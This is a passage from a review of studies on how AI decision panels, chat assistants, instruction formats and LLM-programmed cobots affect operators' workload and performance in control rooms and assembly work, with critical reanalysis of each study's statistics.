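Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, P(h₁ | e) is the probability of the first outcome given the current readings *e*, and U(a, h₁) is the value of that outcome, which is negative if it costs money. Suppose that leaving the valve on automatic carried a 5 per cent risk of a million-dollar explosion, and switching to manual carried a risk of 0.1 per cent. The expected losses would be 50,000 and 1,000 dollars, so the panel would recommend manual control. (These probabilities are invented.)

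The third step includes a safeguard because it is hard to inspect how a program trained by reinforcement learning arrives at a number. The panel displayed the program's exact value only if it fell within the network's range. Otherwise the operator saw only the range.

The researchers could not model the whole plant, so they built a small model for the cooling fault alone. During that fault, the panel first suggested manual control of the cooling water, which did not help. It then advised calling the supervisor, and finally gave a changing series of settings for the reactor's cooling. The researchers had prepared the panel for the three faults that participants would meet. They note that a model of an entire plant would take a lot of work and might give vaguer advice.

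### Faster on the simpler faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that participants with the panel reacted faster to the pressure and nitrogen faults, switching the affected valve from automatic to manual sooner than those without it. Reaction times for the cooling fault hardly differed between the two groups.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the simulator's logs for 87 people from all four groups and found the same pattern. On the two tank faults, the panel group also brought the pressure back to normal sooner and set off fewer alarms. Since the panel could identify a fault before the alarm sounded, some participants probably fixed it in time to prevent the alarm. On the pressure fault, the panel group also opened fewer procedures, so the panel saved them some searching. On the cooling fault, the only significant difference was that the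 panel group acknowledged more alarms.

The researchers then used the logs to estimate each group's chance of success. For the tank faults, success meant that the pressure was normal or recovering at the end and that the plant had not shut down. For the cooling fault, it meant keeping the reactor below the temperature that triggers its most serious alarm. They made the estimates with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

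| Support | Pressure fault (network) | Nitrogen fault (network) | Cooling fault (network) | Cooling fault (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen | 99% | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen, AI panel | 98% | 91% | 31% | 45% |

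Nearly everyone managed the pressure fault, so the time the panel saved there did not affect the outcome. For the nitrogen fault, the panel group did slightly better than the group with only on-screen procedures. Their success rates did not differ significantly, but the consequences were milder with the panel, such as less air getting into the tank.

The two models rank the groups differently for the cooling fault. In the network, people with coloured alarms and a paper booklet did best, and the AI panel did not help. In the regression, every added aid helped a little. The regression appears to treat the four kinds of support as the numbers 1 to 4, with a single coefficient for all of them. Such a model tends to show steady improvement or decline from one group to the next, so it can easily miss an added aid that made performance worse. The network is therefore probably the better guide here,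 although its figures are also rough, with about 20 people in each group.

In the direct comparison of failures, colouring the alarms significantly reduced failures on the cooling fault (p = 0.034), while neither on-screen procedures nor the AI panel made a significant difference. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.) Colour was the only aid that clearly helped in the alarm flood, and it needs no AI and leaves the diagnosis to the operator.

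One explanation is that the panel had less to offer in this scenario, because its model covered only part of the plant and no setting could repair the fault. Another is that the recommended cooling value kept changing. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that participants found it hard to follow the value precisely during the flood, and suggest that future versions allow for the delay between advice and human action.

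Amazu and colleagues also searched the logs for links between participants' behaviour and their failures. The number of alarms had the strongest link, but their method detected none for reaction time, so reaching the right valve sooner does not necessarily mean handling the fault better.

### Less frustration, but as much mental demand

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the scores of 23 people without the panel and 25 people with it. Frustration was significantly lower with the panel, but there was no significant difference in mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort or the overall score.

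If the panel had no effect and the seven comparisons were independent, there would still be a 30 per cent chance that at least one came out significant. The frustration result is plausible, because a clear instruction is a relief when the plant is going wrong, but the study needs repeating to confirm it. Even if the result is real, it would mean that people found the work less frustrating but still had to think as hard.

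Hsieh and colleagues (2012) found a larger effect with a similar assistant, in an experiment cited by Abbas and colleagues. In it, 32 graduate students used a system that helps nuclear plant operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students made 25 per cent fewer errors, decided 25 per cent faster and reported a lower mental workload. That system narrowed down which procedure to open, which is a more limited task than telling the operator what to do from moment to moment.

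### Narrower pupils, but no reliable change in pulse

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed bodily signals from 41 of the participants, 21 with the panel and 20 without it. During the alarms, the panel group's pupils were 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres narrower than the other group's, after adjusting for pupil size before the first alarm (p = 0.003). The researchers call this strong evidence of a lower cognitive load.

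The pupil-size result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Judging by the published figures, the comparison rests on 91 measurements, up to three from each person, and the analysis seems to treat them as independent even though measurements from the same person are not. Pupil size also did not differ between the three faults (p = 0.77), even though the cooling fault was far harder, which a good measure of load should have detected.

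Light may explain part of the difference in pupil size. Eye-tracking recordings show that the panel group looked mostly at the suggestion box during the alarms, while the other group looked at the procedures. If the suggestion box was brighter, that alone would have narrowed the panel group's pupils.

None of the other signals differed significantly between groups. The panel group's pulse was 7 to 9 beats a minute lower for each fault, but pulse varies so much between people that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.148). Their skin conductance was lower on the two tank faults and higher on the cooling fault. Skin temperature was about the same.

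### What participants understood about the plant

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated their own awareness, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. During each fault, a researcher asked them three questions without stopping the simulation and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The panel group's average score was significantly lower.

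Mietkiewicz and colleagues think the group with the panel relied on it too much, while people who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but understood the fault better. If so, the panel removed some of the effort through which operators learn what the plant is doing. The participants' own ratings did not show that anything was missing.

However, the groups got different questions, which Amazu and colleagues list in their description of the design. People without the panel had to say which of two alarms they would check first and why, and then what had caused one of the alarms and what they intended to do. People with the panel had to say what the AI system was about, what it had suggested, and whether it was clear what they were supposed to do and why. Because the panel group's questions were partly about the panel, a lower score does not necessarily mean that a person understood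 the plant less well. The researchers who scored the answers also almost certainly knew who had the panel.

After acting, all participants answered the same last question, in which they had to predict what would now change in the plant and why. The panel group scored significantly lower on the part of the test that seems to correspond to this question, which is the best evidence that their understanding suffered. The effect may well be real, but the overall score does not show how large it was.

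The changed questions also affect another finding. Abbas and colleagues report that people in the panel group who accepted the advice more often and followed it more closely had better situation awareness. These people may have been better at answering questions about the panel only because they had paid more attention to it.

### When the panel itself is work

After the last fault, the panel group rated how much the AI suggestions had added to their workload. Abbas and colleagues write that participants tended to give high ratings. Those who gave the highest ratings reacted faster and had fewer alarms. The researchers could not explain this and call for further study.

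One possible reason is that these participants used the panel most. Accepting each suggestion, entering the exact value and noticing when the advice changed all take attention, which somebody who ignored the panel would not have had to give. Abbas and colleagues compared six participants, and their cases fit this explanation. One relied on the panel and its exact values, recovered the plant quickly and rated the panel as a considerable extra load. Another preferred the on-screen procedures, was slower and had more alarms to deal with. The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because it is so small and the researchers picked the participants for their different styles.

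Participants who thought it important to check the panel's suggestions opened more of the detailed plant displays and looked at things for longer. At least for them, the panel moved some of the load from diagnosis to checking.

The experiment could not show how well this checking worked, because the panel's advice was mostly sound. Its mistaken first suggestions for the nitrogen and cooling faults were brief or did little harm. A panel that confidently recommended the wrong valve would have been a much harder test for the participants.

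### Why the papers summarise the experiment differently

The papers on the panel are all analyses of the same experiment, so they do not confirm one another as separate experiments would. Their conclusions about workload, performance and situation awareness conflict, mostly because the researchers processed the data differently.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues used data from 48 people for the questionnaires in their 2024 paper, 42 for the reaction times and 31 for the smartwatch measurements. Their 2025 paper used 41 people. Abbas and colleagues give a total of 47, but their two groups add up to 48. These differences are small, but they can determine whether a borderline result is significant. In the 2024 paper, the panel group's lower heart rate was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), and the researchers treated it as evidence of a lower workload. The 2025 paper took each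 person's resting pulse into account, and the difference was clearly not significant.

Abbas and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the three faults, which left one number per person. They then charted the two groups, and the panel group had a lower NASA-TLX score. They do not report a significance test for that difference, and the 2024 paper shows that it was within the range of chance. Averaging also hides the most important pattern, which is that the panel's effect on the severity of consequences differed by fault. Abbas and colleagues found nearly the same severity in both groups, but Amazu and colleagues (2025), who kept the faults separate, found milder consequences with the panel for the nitrogen fault and no difference for the other two.

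Abbas and colleagues write in one part of their paper that overall performance was higher without the panel, but in their discussion they write that it was better with the panel. The most likely explanation is how they coded performance. They classified each person's performance as optimal, good or poor, based mostly on how fast the person recovered compared with everybody else. If they coded "optimal" as 1 and "poor" as 3, a higher average would mean a worse result. They ranked consequences this way, from 1 for a safe plant to 5 for an overheated reactor, but the paper does not state the coding for performance, so this explanation is a guess.

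The accuracy measure has the same problem. Abbas and colleagues define it as the squared difference between the value a participant set and the value in the procedure, so a higher number should mean lower accuracy, but they interpret the panel group's higher number as better. The target is also questionable, because the procedure gives a fixed value while the panel adapted its advice to the state of the plant. A participant who followed good advice could have set a value far from the one in the procedure.

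Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that situation awareness increased with the panel, but their own comparison shows that it was lower. In the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the abstract still describes an increase, while the introduction warns of a possible decrease. Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) conclude that the panel reduced workload, but five of the six workload scales and the overall score did not change significantly.

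The best-supported findings are that the panel made people faster on the two simpler faults, did not measurably reduce the mental demand they reported, and gave no clear advantage in the alarm flood. There is weaker evidence that it lowered their frustration and worsened their understanding. Their narrower pupils could mean a lower load, but the questionnaire results do not confirm it.

All of this applies to students with less than an hour of training. Experienced operators know their plant and might diagnose a stuck valve without help, so the panel could save them less time. They might also notice bad advice sooner.

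### Paper or on-screen procedures

A procedure is a simpler aid than an AI recommendation, but whether operators read it on paper or on a screen can also change their load. In the formaldehyde plant, the paper booklet had a table of contents and yellow tags marking each section of the plant. On the screen, participants clicked on a section, then on an alarm, and the steps appeared beside it. The steps had the same format in both versions: find the cause, correct it and check the result.

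*Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* (2024) compares paper and on-screen procedures with 46 participants, half using each version. The paper group had slightly better situation awareness and preferred their version. They also rated the procedures as more supportive for the nitrogen fault, averaging 4.57 against 4.15 for the on-screen group, though the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.06). Ratings for the other two faults were nearly equal.

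People who prefer paper are not necessarily faster with it. In a study by Amazu and colleagues (2025), the on-screen group set the nitrogen valve faster during the pressure fault (p = 0.029). During the nitrogen fault, the paper group had more people among both the fastest and the slowest. The on-screen group acknowledged fewer alarms during the cooling fault. Few other measures differed.

Eye movements may help explain why people might prefer paper. Amazu, Demichela and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats*, found that participants with paper procedures paused their gaze at fewer points and moved their eyes further between them. People who used the screen evidently took in the page in smaller pieces, which could mean they searched more or read more closely. A booklet also has the practical advantage of lying open on the desk while the operator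 uses the screens for the plant, whereas the on-screen version shared its display with the alarm list.

The researchers measured the AI panel's benefit against on-screen procedures, which may not have been the best alternative. In the Bayesian network's estimates for the alarm flood, people with coloured alarms and a paper booklet succeeded 52 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for those with the panel. The two groups also used different formats for the procedures, and the researchers did not test their success rates directly against each other. Separating the effect of the AI from that of the screen would require a group with the AI panel and a paper booklet, which the experiment did not include.

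## Assembly work: written codes, pictures and a chat assistant

Control room operators need a procedure mainly when something goes wrong, but an assembler may need one for every product because many factories now build small batches of different variants at the same bench.

An assembler who builds the same pump all day soon stops thinking about it. If the next pump has its bracket on the other side and takes two extra bolts, she has to remember which variant she is building, which parts it needs, what order they go in and how far she has got. She also has to resist the habit she formed on the last forty pumps.

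An instruction sheet saves her from remembering all this, but using it also takes attention. She reads a line, works out what it means and holds that in mind while she looks for the part, then has to find the line again to check. She has to translate any symbols first, and if the sheet covers every variant, she has to search for hers. All of this is extraneous load, which better instructions could remove.

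### Codes against pictures

Eesee, Varga and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of instruction format in *Impact of work instruction difficulty on cognitive load and operational efficiency*. Thirty students and researchers at a Hungarian university built patterns from six coloured blocks, following pictures in one session and codes in the other. Half started with pictures and half with codes.

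The pictures showed step by step which sides of the blocks should touch. The codes gave the same information in letters and numbers. "Re" stood for the red block, "A" for above, and "T1" to "T4" for the number of places where two blocks touched. To put the red block above the green one so that they touched in two places, a participant had to combine four symbols in her head and then picture the result.

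In each session, participants had five minutes to build two patterns as often as they could. Participants who had not built each pattern three times by then continued until they had.

| Average per person | Pictures | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score (0 to 100) | 40 | 57 |
| Distress (0 to 32) | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Length of session | 5.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Patterns built | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Time per pattern | about 33 seconds | about 79 seconds |

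Mental demand differed most between the two formats, followed by effort, while physical demand and time pressure hardly differed. That fits the idea that the extra load came from decoding. Eesee and colleagues also measured distress with a separate stress questionnaire. The score was 9.0 before the experiment, lower after the pictures and higher after the codes.

A gap of 17 points is large for a change that involves no AI. The codes were deliberately awkward, though, and workers who read the same codes every day would get faster. The result is therefore useful as evidence that format can matter a great deal, but less useful as an estimate of what a factory would gain by switching to pictures.

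Participants did better with the codes on one measure, precision in placing the blocks, which a camera recorded by tracking a marker on each block. Yet they rated their own performance higher with the pictures. Eesee and colleagues suggest that people with easy instructions concentrated on building as many patterns as possible and paid less attention to detail, and that precise work may need a certain amount of load.

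A simpler explanation is that people who spend more than twice as long on a pattern place the blocks more carefully. The researchers would have had to give both groups the same time per pattern to distinguish between the two explanations. They also defined precision only as how exactly the blocks were placed, and did not count how often somebody built the wrong pattern, which is the mistake a confusing instruction would most likely cause.

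### Where the body and the questionnaire disagree

Participants wore skin conductance and pulse sensors on one hand and built with the other. Eesee and colleagues cut the recordings into one-minute pieces and fitted statistical models to identify what the person was doing in each one.

The models were good at telling work from rest, with 90 per cent accuracy for codes and 84 per cent for pictures. They were less accurate at telling codes from pictures, at 76 per cent. Always predicting "codes" would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, because the code sessions lasted longer.

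Skin conductance contradicted the questionnaire. The more short peaks it showed in a minute, the more likely the model was to assign that minute to the pictures, which participants had found much easier. Movement probably explains this, since people who build faster move their hands more, and physical activity also makes them sweat. Accuracy in distinguishing the two formats rose from 76 to 93 per cent when the researchers added data from a motion sensor on the working wrist.

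The pulse results are inconclusive. The model that compared both sessions with rest included heart rate and the average time between heartbeats, which is nearly the inverse of heart rate. Both had negative coefficients for the code session. Taken separately, the heart rate coefficient would mean a slower pulse and the other coefficient a faster one.

The ratings are more believable here because they agree with the time people took. In manual work, skin conductance and pulse probably reflect how busy the hands are more than how hard the person is thinking. Eesee and colleagues themselves warn that such signals may be unreliable where mental and physical work mix, as they do in most assembly jobs.

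### An assistant that answers from the manual

A chat assistant finds the relevant part of an instruction and reads it out, rather than redrawing the instruction. *Assessment of a large language model based digital intelligent assistant* (Colabianchi, Costantino and Sabetta, 2024) reports a test of one at Sapienza University in Rome, using a simplified version of a real company's job of assembling cases for electromedical instruments.

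Participants had to pick the right box by its code, fit two dividers into it, put in the screws, nails and wall plugs, and stick on a label. The details depended on the customer's country. The French box, for instance, took two domed screws, three plugs, four nails and two small screws. When a box code was unreadable, participants had to follow a separate procedure.

The assistant worked by voice alone, in four steps:

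1. *Listen.* Speech recognition software turns the worker's question into text.
2. *Search.* The researchers had split the manual for each country into five short passages, one for general information and one for each stage of the job. The software picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. *Answer.* A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, receives the text it needs from the manual and the last two exchanges with the worker. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and tell it not to make things up.
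4. *Speak.* Another program reads the answer aloud.

Thirty master's students in management engineering took part in December 2023. All first learned the job from the manual and filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Then 15 built two boxes with the assistant, while the other 15 built the same two with the manual. Everyone had unlimited time and filled in the questionnaire again at the end.

### Less time pressure, but slower work

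These are the average ratings for five of the six scales:

| Scale | Assistant group, after training | Assistant group, at the end | Manual group, after training | Manual group, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 53 | 32 | 47 | 42 |
| Physical demand | 23 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| Temporal demand | 37 | 23 | 45 | 47 |
| Effort | 47 | 27 | 38 | 38 |
| Frustration | 30 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| **Average of the five** | **38** | **25** | **34** | **37** |

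The table leaves out performance because the researchers evidently treated a high performance score as good, the reverse of the usual scoring. Performance scores hardly differed between the groups at the end.

Colabianchi and colleagues conclude that the assistant reduced cognitive load, but they report no significance tests. A t-test on their published averages and spreads shows that the final difference in time pressure is very unlikely to be due to chance. The final difference in frustration is probably real too, although it would not be significant after a strict correction for testing several scales. The final differences in mental demand and effort could be due to chance. Mental demand fell by 21 points from its starting level in the assistant group and by 5 in the other, which favours the assistant, but testing that difference would require the individual scores.

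The assistant group felt less rushed although it was slower, averaging 8 minutes and 44 seconds for the two boxes against 6 minutes and 26 seconds for the manual group. Colabianchi and colleagues think the students were more absorbed in the work and so noticed the time less. Waiting for an answer may also have felt like a pause.

The software took up about 130 seconds of the assistant group's time listening and generating answers. Without those seconds, the two groups were almost equally fast, and the researchers argue that better technology would remove the delay. That is plausible, but the assistant would then only match the manual on speed. The students also had no deadline. On a paced line like those where Wollter Bergman and colleagues interviewed workers, an extra minute per box could easily bring back the time pressure that the assistant had relieved.

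### Eleven defects against nineteen

Colabianchi and colleagues see the clearest benefit in quality, since the assistant group made 11 defects and the manual group made 19. The difference looks less solid in their appendix, which lists the defects by person. Six of the 15 people in each group made at least one defect, and two people in the manual group together made 11 of its 19.

The gap in defects also shrank quickly. On the first box, the assistant group made 7 defects and the manual group made 14. On the second, they made 4 and 5. The assistant group had done an extra practice task to get used to the software, which may explain part of its lead on the first box. An assistant may well help most when a variant is new, which would be useful where variants change often, but two boxes are too few to show this.

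Roughly half of the assistant group's defects came from wrong answers. The students asked 286 questions, and the researchers judged 93 per cent of the answers accurate, though a few of those were incomplete. In one wrong answer, the assistant told a student to put one nail in each corner, when the manual called for all four in a single compartment. As Colabianchi and colleagues point out, somebody who knows the job would probably notice this mistake, but a beginner might not.

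They also warn of a "wow effect", in which people may rate a technology more favourably because it is new. The students knew they were trying out an assistant, while the manual group kept using the booklet from the training. Some of the difference in frustration may have arisen because the assistant was new and interesting and the booklet was familiar.

### A newer version of the assistant

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 Turbo with several generations of stronger models. A current model would probably give fewer wrong answers, which would reduce one cause of defects. It is less clear whether a newer model would lower the load further, because the worker would still have to ask, wait and listen.

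Bianchini, Calamo and Colabianchi (2026) came closest to replicating the earlier experiment, with an assistant they built that also checks parts by analysing images. They compared four people who used it with four who did not. The assistant group again made fewer errors and was again slower, spending about 60 per cent of its time on exchanges with the assistant. The researchers rated 79 per cent of the answers fully satisfactory, and image checks were more reliable than voice. The study only mildly supports the earlier finding on errors, because the groups were small and one researcher had also worked on the earlier experiment. The abstract reports no workload results, so the finding on load is unchanged.

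### A voice assistant in a testing laboratory

Students in a quiet room may react differently from people who do the job. Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, tested a voice assistant with staff at the appliance maker Whirlpool. These staff do inspection rather than assembly, trying out ready-to-ship appliances in a laboratory as a customer would.

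The assistant talks staff through the checks, with more detail for novices than for experts, and helps them record defects. They can also ask which defects are most common in a product, or how many faulty orders to expect the next day. The predictions come from automated machine learning, which is software that tries many prediction models on the factory's data and keeps the one that works best. Staff therefore need no expertise in the method.

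The assistant matched each request to a fixed list of things that people might want, rather than using a language model. It matched correctly in 95.3 per cent of 402 turns of conversation, after the developers had removed unusual words and added selection buttons on the tablet. The best model for predicting the type of defect scored 0.84 out of 1 when every case counted equally, but only 0.51 when every type of defect counted equally. It was evidently much weaker on rare defects, which an experienced inspector is least likely to expect.

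Six people took part in the final test: two supervisors, three expert operators and one of intermediate skill. On NASA-TLX scales that apparently ran up to 21, they rated mental, physical and temporal demand and effort below 2.5, and frustration at 4.3. These loads are very low, but Bousdekis and colleagues had no control group and no ratings of the same checks without the assistant, so the work may have been just as easy before. Two people rated the system's general usability excellent, two good and two poor.

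The interviews were more informative about load than the scores. Users liked having their hands free, but they had to pick up the tablet in the middle of a task, so they suggested a headset and a large fixed screen. The checklists also worked badly as speech because they contained long sentences, repetitions and wrong words, which listeners can't skip as readers can. Some users worried that operators who always follow the system's suggestions would become passive and never learn to do without it.

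### What the control group had

At Sapienza, the alternative to the assistant was a written manual that the students had to search. The assistant went straight to the right country's box, gave one step at a time, and left hands and eyes free. A sheet with pictures of the French box, the dividers in place and the right number of screws in each compartment would have offered the first two advantages. It would also have avoided delays and wrong answers, though only speech would have left hands and eyes free.

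Eesee and colleagues found a difference of 17 points between two kinds of instruction, neither of which used AI. At Sapienza, the groups' average scores across five scales differed by 12 points at the end. The tasks and people were too different to compare these numbers directly, but a change of format can evidently have an effect as large as the one Colabianchi and colleagues attribute to the assistant. Their experiment shows that a talking assistant can make work feel easier than a written manual does, but not that it would work better than good picture instructions.

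The manual may be a fair comparison for a company with hundreds of variants. Such a company may never have drawn pictures for them, and an assistant that works from existing text is quick to set up, so the realistic choice may be between the assistant and the manual. But part of the assistant's benefit then comes from making up for a poor document, and a company that already has good instructions should expect less from it.

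Weak comparisons are common in research on assembly aids. *Enhancing Worker Efficiency and Reducing Cognitive Workload Through Assistive Assembly* describes an experiment in which 25 people assembled a simulated window with and without assistance. They reported lower load and made fewer errors with assistance, but no assistance is the easiest baseline to beat. Paper instructions are still a common baseline too. *Experimental Assessment of Digital Work Instructions Supporting Assembly Procedures* (2026) compares them with digital instructions, and *Comparing Paper- and AR-Based Assembly Manuals in Task Performance* (2026) compares them with two kinds of augmented reality, where a display overlays instructions on the worker's view.

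Some studies test an aid against stronger alternatives. *On the Effect of Laser Projection Operator Guidance on Cognitive Workload* (2025) compares laser projection with both video and pictures in a virtual assembly task, with and without an extra memory task. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical dashboard. A similar test of the assembly assistant would have three groups build the same boxes, one from the manual, one from pictures and one with the assistant, all with the same amount of practice.

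Language models may also make good instructions cheaper by helping to write them. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such attempts, including one for helicopter parts. Developers have scored some of them on how closely the wording matches a reference text, or on whether the parts and steps come in the right order. Neither score measures how hard an instruction is to follow, and even a correct instruction can be hard to follow, as the block codes in Hungary were.

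Other systems watch the work and suggest the next step. The system in *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) suggested the right step 76 per cent of the time after learning from a single recording of an expert, and 84 per cent after several. Its developers consider this good enough for advice that a worker is free to ignore. But at 84 per cent, one or two suggestions in a ten-step job would be wrong on average. The worker would not know which ones, so she would have to check them all, and the developers did not test how much attention that takes.

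## Collaborative robots: programming by teach pendant and by plain language

The assistants at the assembly bench gave the operator information but left all the handling to her. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that takes over some of this handling. It may bring parts, hold a workpiece or carry finished pieces away. It can work next to people without a safety cage because it monitors its speed and limits its force.

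An operator has to coordinate with a cobot while it runs, and someone has to reprogram it whenever the product changes. Specialists have usually done the reprogramming, and a line may stand idle until one arrives, so researchers are looking for ways to let operators do it themselves.

### A robot that hands over the parts

Caiazzo, Djapan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Mental Workload and Productivity in Manufacturing*, had ten male engineering students attach wires to plastic plates for 90 minutes at each of three workstations. Every plate took seven wires, in an order that kept changing. The students wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity. The researchers divided the strength of beta waves, which they associate with stress, by that of alpha waves, which they associate with relaxation. A higher ratio should therefore mean a higher load.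 These are the averages from their published data:

| Workstation | EEG ratio | Correct plates (target 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the student works alone, following pictures on a touchscreen | 1.01 | 47.5 |
| Robot-assisted: a cobot also brings each new plate | 0.88 | 61.3 |
| Robot-guided: the cobot brings plates with printed labels that show where the wires go | 0.65 | 72.9 |

The students also rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower when they worked with the cobot. Compared with working alone, they finished 29 per cent more plates with the cobot and 53 per cent more with the cobot and labels. Caiazzo and colleagues report these gains as 18.4 and 33.9 per cent because they calculate them as shares of the 75-plate target.

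Nearly half of the extra plates came with the labels, which spared the students from looking back and forth between screen and plate. The labels are a better instruction format and would probably help without a cobot too.

Everyone used the workstations in the same order, at least four months apart, so practice may explain part of the gain. The EEG data have a more serious problem. In the published table, participants 3 and 8 have identical values to nine decimal places throughout the standard session, and so do participants 6 and 10. In the robot-assisted session, the values within each pair differ by round amounts such as 0.1 or 0.2. Recordings from different people would not show these patterns, so at least part of the table must be wrong. The plate counts and ratings are better evidence than the EEG data.

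### Help from a robot or from a person

*Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* (Testa, Simeone and colleagues, 2025) compared a cobot with a human helper. Eighteen students without dyslexia built two models from Duplo blocks, following written instructions on a screen. In two thirds of the trials, the instructions were in a font that imitates the experience of dyslexia, sometimes with recordings that the student could play instead of reading. Nine students asked a person for the blocks they needed, and the other nine used a touchscreen to request them from a cobot.

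The researchers calculated load on a 0-to-1 scale from heart, skin and eye signals, room conditions and the difficulty of each step, without using a questionnaire. Load was lower with the cobot in both tests. In the second test, it rose from the sixth step onwards for students with a human helper but stayed fairly level for those with the cobot. Asking a person for every block may take more attention than tapping a screen, and a cobot is more predictable.

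Only the first test supports the claim that robot help gives a steadier load. In that test, load varied less between the students with the cobot than between those with a human helper, but in the second test it varied more. The comparison also mixes trials in the dyslexia font with those in normal type, so it cannot show that the cobot helps people with reading difficulties in particular. Testa and colleagues did no significance tests because the groups were so small. Their load score is also doubtful, because in the first test it was higher for students reading normal type than for those reading the difficult font without recordings.

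### Asking for a part by looking at it

Tapping a screen still takes a hand off the work. In *GEAR*, Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025) tested glasses that track where the operator is looking. If she looks at a part for just over half a second, the cobot announces which part it has selected and fetches it. If another part has to go in first, the system alerts her.

Fifteen people assembled two sets of gears, and another fifteen assembled one set while also fastening screws. Everyone worked once with the glasses and once with a touchscreen, in random order. The average NASA-TLX score on the gear task was 17 with the glasses and 24 with the touchscreen, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). On the task with screws, the scores were 16 and 26, which is a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035).

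Shahid and colleagues conclude that the choice of interface matters more as tasks get harder. However, the benefit was 7 points on one task and 10 on the other, and they did not test whether that difference was statistically significant. With the touchscreen, people rated the supposedly harder task only 2 points higher than the other.

On the six scales, people reported lower physical demand with the glasses on both tasks, and less effort and better performance on the harder one. Mental demand and completion time did not differ significantly on either task. The glasses evidently reduced reaching, but there is no good evidence that they reduced mental load.

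### Recording positions one by one

The usual tool for programming a cobot is a teach pendant, a handheld controller with a screen and buttons. An operator might use one to program the cobot to move a bracket from a tray to a pump.

1. She steers the gripper to a point just above the bracket and records the position.
2. She lowers it to the bracket, records that position too, and adds a command to close the gripper.
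3. She raises the arm and records a point from which it can travel safely.
4. She does the same at the pump, with a command to open the gripper.
5. She runs the program slowly and corrects any position that is slightly off.

Most of the cognitive load of programming a robot by teach pendant is extraneous. The operator knows where a bracket should go, but she has to translate that into movements along or around one axis at a time. She also has to keep track of the recorded points and picture the path between them, because the arm may hit something.

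In *Cognitive Workload Analysis in Collaborative Robotic Programming of Manufacturing Assemblies*, Kamran, Shrestha and Nguyen (2025) asked 28 people to program standard assembly tasks with a pendant. Participants who succeeded more often reported less physical demand and effort and rated their own performance higher. Mental demand, time pressure and frustration did not correlate significantly with success, and none of the scales correlated with completion time.

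The researchers suggest that cognitive stress may not influence speed, but a study of 28 people would often miss a moderate correlation. The link between effort and success could also run in either direction, because people who keep failing have to try harder.

Many cobots offer an easier method, in which the operator guides the arm by hand. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a joystick and with hand gestures in a study of eight people. On a scale from 1 to 7, hand guiding averaged 1.7 for mental demand, the joystick 3.9 and gestures 3.7. Demonstrating how to touch a point with a probe took about 20 seconds with hand guiding and about 40 with either alternative. The joystick was physically easier, and the robot repeated the simplest task more reliably after joystick teaching (99 per cent against 88). All eight participants found hand guiding,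 which involves no AI, the easiest method, though the sample is very small.

### Typing a request instead

*Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM‑Supported Industrial Workflows* (Trapero, Robin and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step system that lets the operator describe a change in ordinary language.

1. The operator types a request, for example to include stations 3 and 4 in today's sequence.
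2. The software sends it to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, along with a list of the robot's available functions and one worked example.
3. The model writes a program in the Python language that calls those functions in the right order.
4. The software checks the program for errors and shows the planned sequence as text, so that the operator can check it before the robot moves.

GPT-4o-mini needed 1.2 requests on average to produce a correct program. It is an old and small model by current standards, so writing such programs is no longer the difficult part.

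Twenty-nine people with an average age of 27 tested the system. They placed coloured batteries in a housing at four stations, with 15 seconds at each, and completed ten rounds. Everyone did this once with the language model and once without it, and the researchers varied the order.

Without the model, the cobot's program covered only two of the four stations. At those two, participants copied a colour pattern from a screen, and the cobot took the finished piece away. At the other two, the cobot stood idle, and participants had to work out the pattern by mental arithmetic, choosing batteries of given colours that added up to a target. With the model, the cobot served all four stations and nobody had to do arithmetic.

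| Average | Fixed program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly filled pieces | 27.9% | 1.0% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 73 | 29 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 73 | 35 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 61 | 21 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Blinks a minute | 18.0 | 16.2 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Trapero and colleagues analysed only three of the six NASA-TLX scales, but the drops are so large that the other three would hardly change the overall result.

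### Was the fixed program a fair comparison?

The fixed program was a poor baseline because the two conditions involved different work. One had 20 arithmetic problems and 20 patterns to copy, and the other had 40 patterns. If people made as few mistakes copying patterns in both, they must have got more than half of the arithmetic problems wrong. The experiment mainly shows that copying colours is easier than doing arithmetic under time pressure.

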